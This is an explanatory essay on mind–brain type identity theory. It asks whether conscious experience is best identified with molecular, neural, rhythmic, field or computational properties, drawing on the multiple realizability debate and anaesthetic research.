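# Which physical property is conscious experience? Molecules, neurons, rhythms, fields or abstract patterns

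## What does it mean to identify an experience with a physical property?

The mind–brain identity theory holds that experiences are processes in the brain. It is one kind of physicalism, the broader view that everything about the mind is physical. Its stronger version, type identity theory, holds that each kind of experience is identical to a kind of physical state, so being in pain is having a certain physical property. Three papers in the 1950s brought the theory to prominence. According to Gozzano and Hill's *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, philosophers treated it as the standard answer to the mind–body problem until the early 1960s, abruptly dropped it by the end of that decade, and have recently returned to it.

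The theory leaves open which physical property an experience is. A brain in pain has many physical properties at once. Ions pass through protein channels in cell membranes, neurons fire, large populations of neurons fire in step, an electromagnetic field permeates the tissue, and the brain as a whole carries out a sequence of operations that could be described without mentioning cells. If the pain is the molecular process, only creatures with the relevant molecules can feel it, but if it is the sequence of operations, a suitably programmed computer could feel it too. Current writers on machine consciousness often don't address this choice. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), notes that biological naturalists, who hold that consciousness needs a biological substrate, do not always make clear which property animals have and computers lack,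 or why it should matter. Saad, in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, finds talk of a "close link" between consciousness and biology similarly unclear.

### Experience and identity

In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Block calls consciousness a "mongrel" concept because the one word covers several phenomena. Identity theorists are concerned with phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to undergo something, such as the hurt of a stubbed toe or the look of a ripe tomato. Block told the physicist Sean Carroll in a January 2026 podcast interview that nobody can define it and that one has to point to it instead. One way to do so is with the inverted spectrum, the hypothesis that things two people both call red look to one of them the way green things look to the other. The two might sort and name colours alike, and the supposed difference would be only in how things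 look to them. Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for deciding, reasoning and reporting. He thinks a simple animal might have phenomenal consciousness with little access consciousness, and that a machine might have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness.

As a working test, Gozzano and Hill suggest counting a property as experiential if, according to ordinary psychology, nobody can fully grasp it without having had the experience. Pains, tastes, emotional feelings and mental images pass this test, but a belief about Cleopatra does not. Most type identity theorists leave beliefs aside because the content of beliefs involves people and places outside the skull.

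Identity is a stronger relation than correlation or causation. Water and H2O are one substance, which people knew as water long before chemists described it as H2O. Water doesn't cause H2O or merely occur alongside it. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place proposed that consciousness is a brain process in the same sense that lightning is a motion of electric charges. He did not mean that "consciousness" and "brain process" are synonyms, since someone can describe a toothache while knowing nothing about brains, just as someone can recognise a table without knowing that it is an old packing case. Place contrasted identity with the relation between the moon and the tides. Their movements correlate systematically, but they are two things with a causal connection between them, so nobody concludes that a record of tide levels is a record of the moon's phases.

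Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, held that sensations are identical to brain processes in the strict sense, as 7 is identical to the smallest prime number greater than 5. Whatever is true of the brain process is then true of the experience, including its location between the ears. Smart thought that even calling the two correlated conceded too much, because a correlation takes two things. A detective can match a footprint to the burglar who left it, but cannot match the burglar to himself. If sensations were instead something extra, they would have to be attached to the brain by laws unlike any others in science. Herbert Feigl, whose long essay of 1958 is the third of the founding papers, called such sensations "nomological danglers", and Smart found them impossible to believe in.

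Correlations still matter to identity theorists, as Gozzano and Hill explain. Researchers can hope to establish that an instance of X occurs when and only when an instance of Y occurs. This generalisation can be true and informative even if X and Y are the same property, and their identity would explain why it holds. Identity theorists therefore expect a perfect correlation between pain and some brain property. Many dualists expect it too, because they think pain is non-physical and accompanies the brain state, so the correlation alone can't show which view is right.

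Place and Smart thought the identities they proposed were contingent, meaning that they were true but could have been false. Gozzano and Hill hold that an identity is necessary if it is true at all. The difference matters for creatures unlike us, because if pain is necessarily the same thing as some property P, then no being could be in pain without P, however it is built.

### Types, tokens and roles

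The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates the distinction between types and tokens with the string of numerals 1 1 2, which contains two types of numeral and three tokens, or particular instances. Token identity theorists hold that each particular pain is identical with some physical event. Jones's present pain in her right arm, for example, might be an event in her somatosensory cortex, the part of the brain that maps the body's surface. Type identity theorists add that the property of being a pain is a physical property, which all pains share. Type identity implies token identity, but not the reverse. Token identity alone doesn't settle whether a silicon system could feel pain, because it allows Jones's pain to be a neural event and a robot's pain an electronic one, with nothing physical in common that makes both of them pains.

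The claim that phenomenal properties are physical properties is in one respect newer than the identity theory. Tartaglia (2013) points out that Place and Smart accepted that sensations exist but rejected phenomenal properties such as painfulness, which Place thought mythological. Many later physicalists accept these properties and count them as physical, so they have to say which physical property painfulness is.

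For decades the stock answer was "pain is C-fibre firing". Polger and Sufka (2004), in *Closing the Gap on Pain*, advise treating the phrase as a placeholder for whatever process neuroscience eventually identifies. Read literally, it is false, and Puccetti's critical note of 1977 was aptly titled *The Great C-Fiber Myth*. C-fibres are thin nerve fibres, about a micrometre across and without an insulating myelin sheath, that carry signals from damaged tissue to the spinal cord. Thicker, faster A-delta fibres also carry these signals. When someone stubs a toe, A-delta fibres bring on the sharp first pain and C-fibres the dull throb that follows. The signals then travel from the spinal cord to the thalamus and several regions of cortex.

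Finding the right brain region does not tell us which physical property an experience is, either. Polger and Sufka describe a 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged the cortex that maps his left hand. A laser pulse to that hand, at three times the strength that hurt his foot, produced no pain that he could locate or describe, only a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between fingertips and shoulder. In healthy volunteers, experimenters used hypnotic suggestion to change how unpleasant a pain was without changing its intensity. Blood flow in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the brain's inner surface, rose and fell with the unpleasantness. Polger and Sufka conclude that activity there explains the emotional side of pain, but "activity" does not specify a physical property. Blood flow indicates where tissue is working harder, and it would rise whether the unpleasantness was a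 molecular event, a pattern of firing or a rhythm. Smart's own theory referred only to a "brain process of sort X", and he admitted that what separates the brain processes that are experiences from the rest was "at present unknown".

Functionalism, the main rival to type identity theory within physicalism, defines a mental state by its role, meaning its pattern of causes and effects. For example, tissue damage typically causes pain, and pain causes distress and withdrawal. The physical state that fills this role in a given creature is the role's realizer in that creature. *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, J. J. C. Smart's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses an example from electronics. "Amplifier" names a role in a circuit diagram, and the realizer may be a valve in one radio and a transistor in another.

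Philosophers speak of multiple realization when physically different states fill the same role. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam used this idea to argue against type identity. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all feel pain, he argued, but their brains differ radically in physical structure. He concluded that no single physical kind accompanies pain in all of them, so pain is not identical with any physical kind. David Lewis also began from roles, but he concluded that pain is whatever state fills the pain role. In humans that is a certain brain state, and in octopuses it can be a different state, just as the winning lottery number can differ from week to week. Functionalists instead identify pain with the more abstract property of having some state or other that fills the role. Brittleness is a similar property, since glass and biscuits are both brittle but break for different microscopic reasons.

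### Grain, and a ladder of candidates

The functionalist's abstract property and Lewis's brain state differ in grain, meaning how much physical detail they require. A property S is coarser than a property P, and P finer than S, when every possible system with P also has S but some possible system has S without P. Scarlet, for example, is finer than red. Red and square can't be compared in this way, since neither guarantees the other.

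Smart's encyclopedia entry uses hedges to illustrate how the same facts support types at several levels of detail. English gardeners clip the tops of box hedges into peacocks, which all have the same shape when seen from the path, though no two have the same twigs up close. Smart expected his toothache today to be very similar to yesterday's, quite similar to his wife's and somewhat similar to his cat's, and he saw no sharp cutoff for how similar they must be to share a type.

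Wilfrid Sellars raised a different puzzle that is also called the "grain problem". He asked how an expanse of colour can look continuous throughout if the experience of it is a state of a brain made of separate particles. His worry counts against identifying experience with any property of such a brain, however finely that property is specified.

The candidates that neuroscientists and philosophers have put forward run roughly from fine to coarse.

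| Candidate | What a system needs | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Particular ions, channels, receptors and transmitters in a working arrangement | Which individual molecules of each kind take part |
| Neurons and spikes | Nerve cells of certain types, firing in a certain pattern | Some of the chemistry behind the firing |
| Population rhythms | Many units whose activity rises and falls together at a certain frequency | Which unit fires on which cycle |
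| Fields | An electromagnetic field with a certain form in space and time | What generates the field |
| Abstract electrochemical patterns | Electrical and chemical signalling that interact in a certain way | The particular chemicals |
| Computation | A certain organisation of inputs, internal steps and outputs | Anything that leaves those steps intact |

Others divide the range differently. Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, lists strictly physical, physiological, neuronal and computational descriptions. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort objections to digital consciousness by level of granularity. Their levels correspond to those of the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it follows and the hardware that carries out the procedure. Neither scheme has an obvious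 separate place for an abstract electrochemical pattern, the sort of property Block's position calls for. Carroll describes Block as open to consciousness in a system with different chemical reactions, provided that they carried out the same sort of physiology.

The ladder is only approximate. Its lowest rung has to mean molecules in their working arrangement, since a vial of serotonin contains the right molecule but computes nothing. Rhythms and fields fit less well, because they differ from their neighbours in kind as well as in detail. A complete record of when every neuron in a population fires does fix the population's rhythm, so the rhythm is coarser than the full firing pattern. But rhythm and computation can vary independently, since two systems could pulse at the same frequency while computing different things, or compute the same thing with no common pulse. A field is a physical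 entity distinct from the cells whose currents produce it. Spike timing alone does not determine the field's form, which also depends on where the cells lie and which way they point, and in principle something other than cells could generate a similar field. Moving from spikes to fields therefore identifies experience with a different physical thing, rather than with the same thing described in less detail.

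### One pain, many properties

Suppose a woman has just stubbed her toe and now feels a dull, throbbing pain. Let P be the molecular process in her brain, specified in full detail, and let S be the causal organisation that P ensures, described without reference to chemistry. Whenever she reports this pain, she has P and therefore S. Suppose also that she has neither once the pain fades. Her reports then fit "pain = P" and "pain = S" equally well. They fit just as well if pain is equated with any property of intermediate abstraction that comes and goes with it. Papineau speaks of a "whole sheaf" of such structural properties.

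Pain can correlate with several properties at once, but it can be identical to only one of them. If pain were both P and S, then P would be S, and it isn't, because something could have S without P. Papineau's example is a silicon doppelganger, an imagined being with our detailed causal structure but a silicon-based chemistry. If pain is S, the doppelganger feels pain when pricked; if pain is P, it feels none, even if it winces. The two identities have different implications only for beings that have S, the coarser property, without P, because nothing can have P without S.

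Pain is one particular experience. Being conscious at all, or having some experience rather than none, is a more general property, roughly as being coloured is more general than being red, and it may be a physical property of a different grain. Anything in pain is conscious, so anything with the physical property that is pain must also have the one that is consciousness. If consciousness requires carbon chemistry, then so does every particular experience. But human pain might require carbon chemistry even if consciousness doesn't, in which case the silicon doppelganger could be conscious and would feel something when pricked, though not what we feel.

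Pain might also combine two physical properties. A fine-grained chemical property would make a state conscious, and a coarser pattern would make it a pain rather than an itch. A silicon system could then have the same pattern as us but feel nothing, because it would lack the chemical property.

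## Must minds and brains be described at the same level of detail?

If pain is identical to a fine-grained property of human brains, an octopus without that property cannot feel pain. Putnam (1975) based the best-known objection to type identity theory on this consequence in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967 under another title.

Putnam thought identity theory made sense but was probably false. Like Place, he held that pain could be a brain state even though people can recognise it without knowing anything about brains, just as they can tell that a stove is hot without knowing about molecules.

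For the identity theory to be true, Putnam argued, there has to be a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all have, since they all feel pain. Any physically possible creature that can't feel pain must be unable to have that state, and the laws of nature must guarantee that any extraterrestrial in pain would have it. Putnam allowed that such a state might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, yet have nearly the same structure, so perhaps evolution always arrives at the same pain state too. He called this "certainly an ambitious hypothesis". He also thought identity theorists were making a claim about every psychological state, so one counterexample would refute them. He suggested hunger, since mammals and octopuses both get hungry and their brains probably differ physically when they do.

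Putnam himself proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He modelled an organism as a probabilistic automaton, a generalised version of Turing's abstract computing machine. A table gives the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory input. The table defines the internal states only by their place in this pattern, so a system made of neurons or circuits could have them, and Putnam remarked that an immaterial soul could too. He also pointed out that we identify hunger and thirst by behaviour. Similar behaviour gives us some reason to expect a similar functional organisation, but much less reason to expect similar physical details.

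The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the argument to two premises: at least some mental kinds have physically distinct realizers, and a kind with several distinct realizers can't be identical to any one of them. The conclusion follows from these premises, so critics have mostly attacked the first. The evidence for it concerns either actual animals, such as octopuses, or merely possible beings, such as silicon androids. Philosophers use "multiple realization" for the actual cases and "multiple realizability" for the possible ones.

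### One grain for minds, another for brains

Bechtel and Mundale (1999) argue in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* that the first premise is appealing because Putnam described mental states and brain states at different levels of detail. He described hunger and pain broadly enough for humans and octopuses to share them, but brains so narrowly that no two species could share a brain state.

Bechtel and Mundale start from how neuroscientists decide that two brains are in the same state. In the conference version of their paper (1997), they call the philosophers' notion of a brain state "something of a philosopher's fiction". Neuroscientists talk about activity in a brain area, so they first have to decide where each area begins and ends. In 1909 Korbinian Brodmann published a map that divided the human cortex into 47 areas by cell type and layer thickness. He compared 55 species of mammal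 and gave the same number to areas that he thought corresponded. Felleman and van Essen later distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque monkey. Only a minority of these could be identified by cell structure, about half by the orderly layout of the visual field across the tissue, and nearly all by their connections to other areas. Layout and connections both bear on what an area does, so a map based on them is partly a map of functions.

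Bechtel and Mundale add that researchers expect such maps to carry over from one brain to another. Researchers study vision in macaques to understand it in humans. In brain imaging, they fit each volunteer's brain to a common set of coordinates and average the results. Averaging cancels individual differences, yet clear patterns remain. So at the level of detail neuroscientists use, brains that share a function usually share a brain state too. The differences that impressed Putnam appear only when someone describes the brain in more detail than the mind.

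Pain in humans and octopuses is an example. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, summarises Bechtel and Mundale's claim that if we describe the two nervous systems as loosely as we usually describe pain, they have as much in common as the two pains do. On their view, the pains also differ when we describe them in more detail. The table adds some details for illustration.

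| How we describe the pain | How we describe the nervous system | What we find |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsely: injury causes it, and it leads the animal to protect itself | Coarsely: activity in circuits that register damage and organise a response | One kind of pain, one kind of neural state |
| Finely: the human winces and complains, the octopus squirts ink | Finely: the human circuits include cortex, the octopus's do not | Two kinds of pain, two kinds of neural state |
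| Coarsely | Finely | One kind of pain, two kinds of neural state |

Multiple realization follows only if minds and brains are described at different levels of detail. Bechtel and Mundale also say that no level of detail is correct in itself, because whether two things are the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. Human and octopus hunger count as the same for someone studying why animals seek food at all, but as different for someone studying which foods they seek and how.

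### Can the grains be matched?

Kenneth Aizawa, a philosopher who defends multiple realization, doubts that brain maps show this much. In his blog post *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, he distinguishes where a function is located from how the part that performs it is built. A tailpipe is always at the end of a car's exhaust system, but manufacturers make tailpipes in many ways. Likewise, the primary visual cortex, or V1, might do the same job in everyone while its cells are arranged differently in each person. One reader objected that neuroscientists identify V1 partly by how its cells are arranged, which leaves less room for variation than the tailpipe example suggests.

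There is evidence of some variation. Aizawa and Gillett, in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, cite recordings by Hubel and Wiesel in which neighbouring V1 cells responded to lines at scattered angles, and the scatter differed between animals of the same species. Even in adults, a small percentage of the spines through which neurons receive signals appear or vanish over a few months. But Aizawa and Gillett concede that nobody has yet tied such differences to any particular psychological property. Bechtel and Mundale could therefore reply that animals with slightly different wiring also see slightly differently. Figdor points to imaging studies in which different people, or one person on different occasions, used different brain areas for the same task. Neuroscientists call this "degeneracy", and the fact that they have a term for it counts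 against the idea that their methods assume multiple realization is false. Aizawa (2009), in *Neuroscience and multiple realization*, likewise denies that the success of brain mapping undermines multiple realization. Scientists could use psychological functions to map brains, and compare brains across species, even if those functions had several realizers.

Sungsu Kim (2002), in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, objects that Bechtel and Mundale's examples are homologous traits, which species inherit from a common ancestor. Humans and macaques have similar visual areas for that reason, so the similarity doesn't show whether a differently built brain could do the same work. Kim thinks the evidence has to come from traits that evolved independently. Octopus and primate eyes evolved independently, but Mark Couch used them in 2004 to defend Bechtel and Mundale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia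 of Philosophy, he noted that the two eyes have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, so they respond to different stimuli at different speeds. Their functions are similar, but Putnam's argument requires them to be identical. Weiskopf, in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, disagrees about vision more generally, arguing that different mechanisms in different species do converge on the same functional properties, and that we don't need an artificially coarse description to see this.

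The advice to match grains is itself hard to follow. In another post, *What is "the grain problem"?*, Aizawa asks what a series of grains would look like for the brain. For the mind, it is easy to give a series that goes from vision to colour vision to three-colour vision. For the brain, readers suggested progressively smaller regions, or progressively more specific kinds of visual processing. Aizawa answered that the series must also include a description coarse enough to cover both humans and octopuses, which these suggestions didn't supply. A more promising proposal was to use statistical properties of whole populations of neurons, which can stay stable while the individual cells and connections vary. Zerilli (2017), in *Multiple realization and the commensurability of taxonomies*, concludes that nobody can follow Bechtel and Mundale's advice as they state it. He also thinks it gives the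 false impression that matching grains would virtually guarantee mind–brain identity.

The coarse row of the table supports this worry. Its description, "circuits that register damage and organise a response", would fit a well-designed robot as well as a brain. If the robot's circuits count, the identity theorist has described mind and brain at the same level of detail by adopting a property very close to the functionalist's. If only living neurons count, the identity theorist needs a reason for requiring them, and matching the levels of detail doesn't provide one.

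### Which physical differences matter?

Zerilli thinks the debate needs a principled way to decide which differences count, and he finds the beginnings of one in Lawrence Shapiro's work. In a 2000 paper, Shapiro compared two waiter's corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium. Both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork, so the physical difference doesn't affect how the corkscrews work, and the two count as one realization of a corkscrew. A winged corkscrew, which lifts the cork with a pair of geared levers, is a better candidate for a second realization.

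Polger and Shapiro developed this into a test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the test in detail. To pass, two systems must perform the same function in different ways, and the differences between their mechanisms must contribute to that function. Differences that merely make one system perform better or worse don't qualify. The mechanisms must also differ more than we would expect from the differences in performance alone. Vertebrates' camera-like eyes and insects' compound eyes meet these conditions.

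Multiple realization requires different mechanisms to perform the same function, and many favourite examples from neuroscience fail this test. In one experiment, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see. Polger (2024), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, reports the sceptics' reply that the function was not quite the same, because these ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones, and that the mechanism was less different than it first appeared, because their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. Polger and Shapiro accept that multiple realization occurs, but deny that it is common enough to favour functionalism over identity theory. Cao reaches a similar view by arguing that much of the brain's chemistry serves metabolism and signalling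 at once, so few other materials could do everything a brain does.

Polger and Shapiro argue in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* that computers make multiple realization seem more obvious than it is. The same word processor runs on many machines, so people assume that minds, if they compute, must also be able to run on different hardware. But "abstract" has two senses. A mathematical object, such as a Turing machine with infinite memory, is abstract because it isn't physical. A description of a physical process is abstract when it leaves out details, as when physicists describe a ball rolling down a slope, but the process may still depend on those details.

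The corkscrew test works because everyone agrees on what corkscrews are for, but there is no such agreement about experience. If pain is a causal organisation, the difference between carbon and silicon may matter no more than the difference between steel and aluminium does in a corkscrew. If pain is a molecular process, the difference in chemistry decides whether there is any pain. We would need to know which property pain is before we could apply the test to the silicon doppelganger.

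### Identities without a single shared property

An identity theorist can also accept, as Lewis did, that pain is one physical state in humans and another in octopuses. Several philosophers have cited temperature as a scientific example of this kind of variation. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid it is something different, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Jaegwon Kim called identities limited to one kind of thing "local reductions". An example would be that, for anything built like a human, being in pain is being in a particular brain state. Kim expected the relevant groups to be narrower than species. If the physical states that realize pain vary between individuals, or within one brain over time, the groups must shrink until each identity covers one person at one moment.

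Separate identities for each species are easier to accept for hunger, understood as whatever makes an animal look for food, than for an experience. If human and octopus pain both hurt, they have hurting in common, and two separate identities leave open which physical property that is. The identity theorist could deny that the two pains feel alike in any respect, but would need a reason. Or the shared feel could consist in the shared role, in which case hurting is a functional property. We also can't learn anything about a silicon being from a local identity for humans, because it applies only to things built like us.

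Someone who wants a single property for all pains could instead join the local properties with "or", so that pain is the human state or the octopus state or any other state on the list. Block discusses such disjunctive properties in connection with Commander Data, a fictional android. Putnam thought this approach "does not have to be taken seriously". Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that such a property would probably not be a kind recognised by any physical science or appear in any scientific law.

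Jaegwon Kim agreed about the lists but used the point against Putnam's side. In 1992 he observed that jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample a geologist has tested is jadeite, the results are no guide to nephrite, so "jade" is a poor term for stating laws. Kim held that a particular pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. If those states are as varied as Putnam believed, pain is like jade and isn't a single scientific kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, physicalists who accept multiple realization must then say either that mental types are not genuine properties that make a causal difference or that they are identical to physical types.

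The comparison with jade works less well for experience. Jadeite and nephrite look alike but are different minerals, and geologists could discover that the likeness was superficial. Pains are alike in how they feel, and that feeling is what the identity theorist set out to identify with something physical. A list of physical states doesn't explain why all of them hurt, so it gives us no way to tell whether some state of a silicon system belongs on it.

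### Lining up the two scales

Bechtel and Mundale's reply shows that "pain is not a physical property of brains" does not follow from "octopus brains differ from ours" alone. Anyone who argues this way must also show that octopus pain is the same as ours at the level of detail at which the brains differ. This is hard to show for experience, because an octopus's inking and withdrawal from injury don't reveal how closely its pain resembles ours.

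Their advice is less helpful for choosing a level of detail, because they let the purpose of the comparison decide. That is reasonable when mapping the visual system, but whether the silicon doppelganger feels anything when pricked doesn't seem to depend on why anyone asks.

Matching also leaves open how the two scales of detail line up. Experiences, like physical properties, can be sorted from coarse to fine, as from pain in general to throbbing pain to exactly this throb. Matching requires coarser experiences to go with coarser physical properties. Pain in general might then go with a causal organisation that silicon could share, or with an organisation of living neurons that humans and octopuses share and silicon lacks. Both pairings meet the requirement and fit everything we know about humans and octopuses.

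## Could experience be a molecular event?

The smallest-scale candidates are molecular events. Most of the evidence about them comes from drugs, because anaesthetics and psychedelics bind to particular proteins and drastically change experience.

### Inside a synapse

Neurons pass most of their signals at chemical synapses. When an electrical impulse reaches the end of the sending neuron, calcium ions enter and cause small packets of a transmitter chemical to empty into the gap between the cells. The transmitter crosses the gap and binds to receptors, which are proteins in the membrane of the receiving neuron. Many receptors are also channels that open when the transmitter binds, letting ions flow through and change the voltage across the membrane. Glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire. GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, usually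 makes it less likely, because GABA-A receptors let in negatively charged chloride ions. Other receptors have no channel and instead set off chemical reactions inside the cell.

At rest, a magnesium ion blocks the channel of the NMDA receptor, a type of glutamate receptor. The ion leaves only when the receiving neuron is already partly excited, so the channel opens when both neurons are active at about the same time. Calcium then flows in and triggers reactions that strengthen the synapse. According to McGill University's educational website on the brain, NMDA receptors thereby help link neurons into assemblies, which are groups of cells with strong mutual connections.

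If an experience is a molecular event, that event could be the release of the transmitter, its binding, the flow of ions or the reactions inside the cell. These normally follow one another within a fraction of a second, but drugs can separate them. The anaesthetic ketamine blocks the NMDA receptor's channel, so glutamate can bind without any ions getting through. If an experience stopped while glutamate went on binding as before, the experience could not be the binding.

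The opening of one NMDA receptor is not a plausible candidate for experience, because these receptors also operate in the spinal cord, which few people think has experiences of its own.

### Receptors, brain chemistry and microtubules

Hans Flohr, a brain researcher at the University of Bremen, built a theory of consciousness around the NMDA receptor. He argues in *The NMDA receptor and general anaesthetic action* that conscious states depend on higher-order representations, in which the brain represents its own states. In his account, large assemblies of neurons realize these representations, and NMDA synapses in the cortex bind the neurons into assemblies. He thinks anaesthetics abolish consciousness by directly or indirectly inhibiting this binding. Flohr adds in *An information-processing theory of anesthesia* that NMDA receptor activation determines how fast assemblies form. He holds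 that people lose consciousness if and only if the brain's representational activity falls below a critical threshold.

In a 1995 paper that reused Smart's title, *Sensations and Brain Processes*, however, Flohr identified the appearance of conscious states with the occurrence of higher-order, self-referential representations, not with the receptor's activity. The NMDA receptor is how brains form these representations quickly enough. Flohr's premises would allow an artificial synapse to support consciousness if it formed assemblies at the same rate. A molecular identity theorist would have to add that the receptor's activity is part of the experience itself.

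The sleep researcher Allan Hobson proposed a broader chemical theory. Brainstem neurons that release serotonin and noradrenaline fire steadily when we are awake, slow down in non-REM sleep and almost stop in REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur. But acetylcholine is plentiful in both waking and REM sleep. According to *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (Chalmers, 2000), Hobson represents the brain's neurochemical state as a point in a three-dimensional space, with waking, REM sleep and non-REM sleep in different regions.

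Chalmers classes these as "background states" of consciousness, as opposed to specific experiences such as seeing a horizontal line. Two people who are wide awake may have much the same levels of serotonin and acetylcholine while one looks at a tomato and the other listens to a violin. Being awake might therefore consist in Hobson's chemical levels, but something else would have to distinguish seeing the tomato from hearing the violin.

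The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff developed orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), a theory that links experience to microtubules, the hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that form part of every neuron's internal skeleton. In quantum theory, a system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, but anyone who measures it finds only one. Penrose proposed that superpositions also collapse to one state by themselves, after a time of roughly ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the superposed arrangements of matter. Larger superpositions therefore collapse sooner. According to *Conscious active inference II* (Wiest and Puniani, 2025), Orch OR identifies moments of experience with a property of this collapse as it selects one of many possible states of the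 electric dipoles in microtubules.

Wiest and Puniani say that for this to work, the quantum state must survive at body temperature and extend across many neurons. It must also respond to the voltages across the neurons' membranes and influence them, since those voltages carry information from the senses and commands to the muscles.

Warm surroundings normally destroy superpositions quickly. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Defenders of Orch OR replied that he had assumed far too large a distance between the superposed positions, and their own calculation gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Even the longer of these times is only about a tenth of the duration of a nerve impulse.

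Wiest and Puniani regard more recent experiments, in which microtubules showed superradiance, as decisive evidence that microtubules can support collective quantum effects at room temperature. Superradiance is an unusually bright emission of light by many molecules acting together. But light emission by isolated microtubules is very different from a superposition that spans many neurons in a living brain. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026), which favours a quantum account, cites measurements showing that absorbed energy travelled 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule, falling to 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. All three distances are shorter than a single tubulin unit, which is about 8 nanometres long.

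### Switches and constituents

The injected anaesthetics propofol and etomidate strengthen the response of GABA-A receptors to GABA. In *General anesthetic actions in vivo strongly attenuated by a point mutation*, Jurd and colleagues (2003) tested how much of the drugs' effect depends on one small part of this receptor. They created mice with a single altered amino acid in the β3 subunit, a protein found in some GABA-A receptors. Both drugs stop normal mice from pulling away from a painful stimulus, but the mutants still pulled away. The mutants also lost their righting reflex, the tendency to turn over when placed on their backs, for a much shorter time. The inhaled anaesthetics enflurane and halothane worked almost as well in the mutants as in normal mice.

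Zeller, Arras and colleagues (2007), in *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors*, found the same pattern after breeding the mutation into two standard strains of mice. Etomidate abolished the righting reflex for an average of 30 minutes in normal mice and 14 in mutants of one strain, and for 18 and 6 minutes in the other. The steroid anaesthetic alphaxalone, which the mutation doesn't affect, lowered heart rate and temperature equally in normal and mutant mice, so the mutants were not resistant to anaesthetics in general. Propofol also impaired memory about equally in normal and mutant mice.

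The drugs completely failed to stop the mutants from pulling away, but this is weak evidence about experience, because anaesthetics suppress such movements mainly by acting on the spinal cord. Researchers treat loss of the righting reflex as a sign of unconsciousness, but an animal may also fail to turn over because it can't move. The mutants also differ from normal mice in ways other than their response to drugs. Abdulzahir, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Memory, Sedation, and Receptor Kinetics*, note that the mutation changes the receptor's sensitivity to GABA itself, and they found that the mutants did worse on a memory test without any anaesthetic.

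Even if propofol does remove experience by acting on these receptors, it doesn't follow that experience consists in anything the receptors do. Propofol strengthens inhibition, so neurons fire less and the circuits that depend on their firing become less active. If the experience is the activity of those circuits, propofol removes it by suppressing that activity. Likewise, if an experience requires a molecule to be active, the molecule may only switch on the circuit whose activity is the experience.

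Experience in animals like us depends on the brain's energy supply, but few would say that a toothache is energy production. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) reviews evidence on complex I, a group of proteins that cells use to produce energy. Defects in complex I change the sensitivity of worms and mice to inhaled anaesthetics. One such anaesthetic, isoflurane, inhibits complex I, which leaves synapses short of energy. Chalmers makes a related distinction between the "core" processes that correlate with an experience and the background conditions that let the core function. Disabling a molecule stops the experience whether the molecule is part of the core or the background.

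To find out whether a molecule is a constituent of an experience or only a switch for it, an experimenter would have to keep the circuit active without the molecule. If a drug blocked a receptor and the experience stopped, the experimenter could try to restart the circuit by other means. If the experience returned while the receptor was still blocked, the receptor was only a switch.

Some animal experiments come close to this. The 2026 review describes research in which activating astrocytes, cells that support neurons, in the parabrachial region of the brainstem made animals less sensitive to isoflurane and quicker to wake from it. Isoflurane was presumably still binding to its usual targets. But activating the astrocytes may also have restored some later molecular process, and a molecular theorist could say that the experience was that process.

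### Experience with a receptor blocked

If an experience is a molecular process, nobody can have the experience without the process. Cases where the experience continues without the process are therefore more informative than cases where both stop.

Ketamine is a problem for any theory that identifies consciousness with NMDA-receptor activity. It blocks these receptors, yet people under ketamine often have intense dreams and hallucinations, according to the review *General Anesthesia*. The brain's response to a magnetic pulse is almost as complex under ketamine as in waking. The response is very different under xenon, which also blocks NMDA receptors, and under propofol, which has a different main target. So knowing the main targets of two drugs isn't enough to predict whether they will affect the brain in similar ways. The comparison between xenon and ketamine isn't perfect, because xenon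 also blocks transmission through AMPA receptors, another kind of glutamate receptor, as *Effect of Xenon on Excitatory and Inhibitory* reports.

A defender of the NMDA theory could answer that ketamine leaves enough of the right receptors working. According to *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, ketamine probably acts mostly on NMDA receptors in inhibitory neurons, so these neurons stop inhibiting excitatory ones. Assemblies of excitatory neurons could then keep forming during the dream. But this answer depends on which cells contain the receptors and how those cells are connected, so the theory is no longer about the molecule alone.

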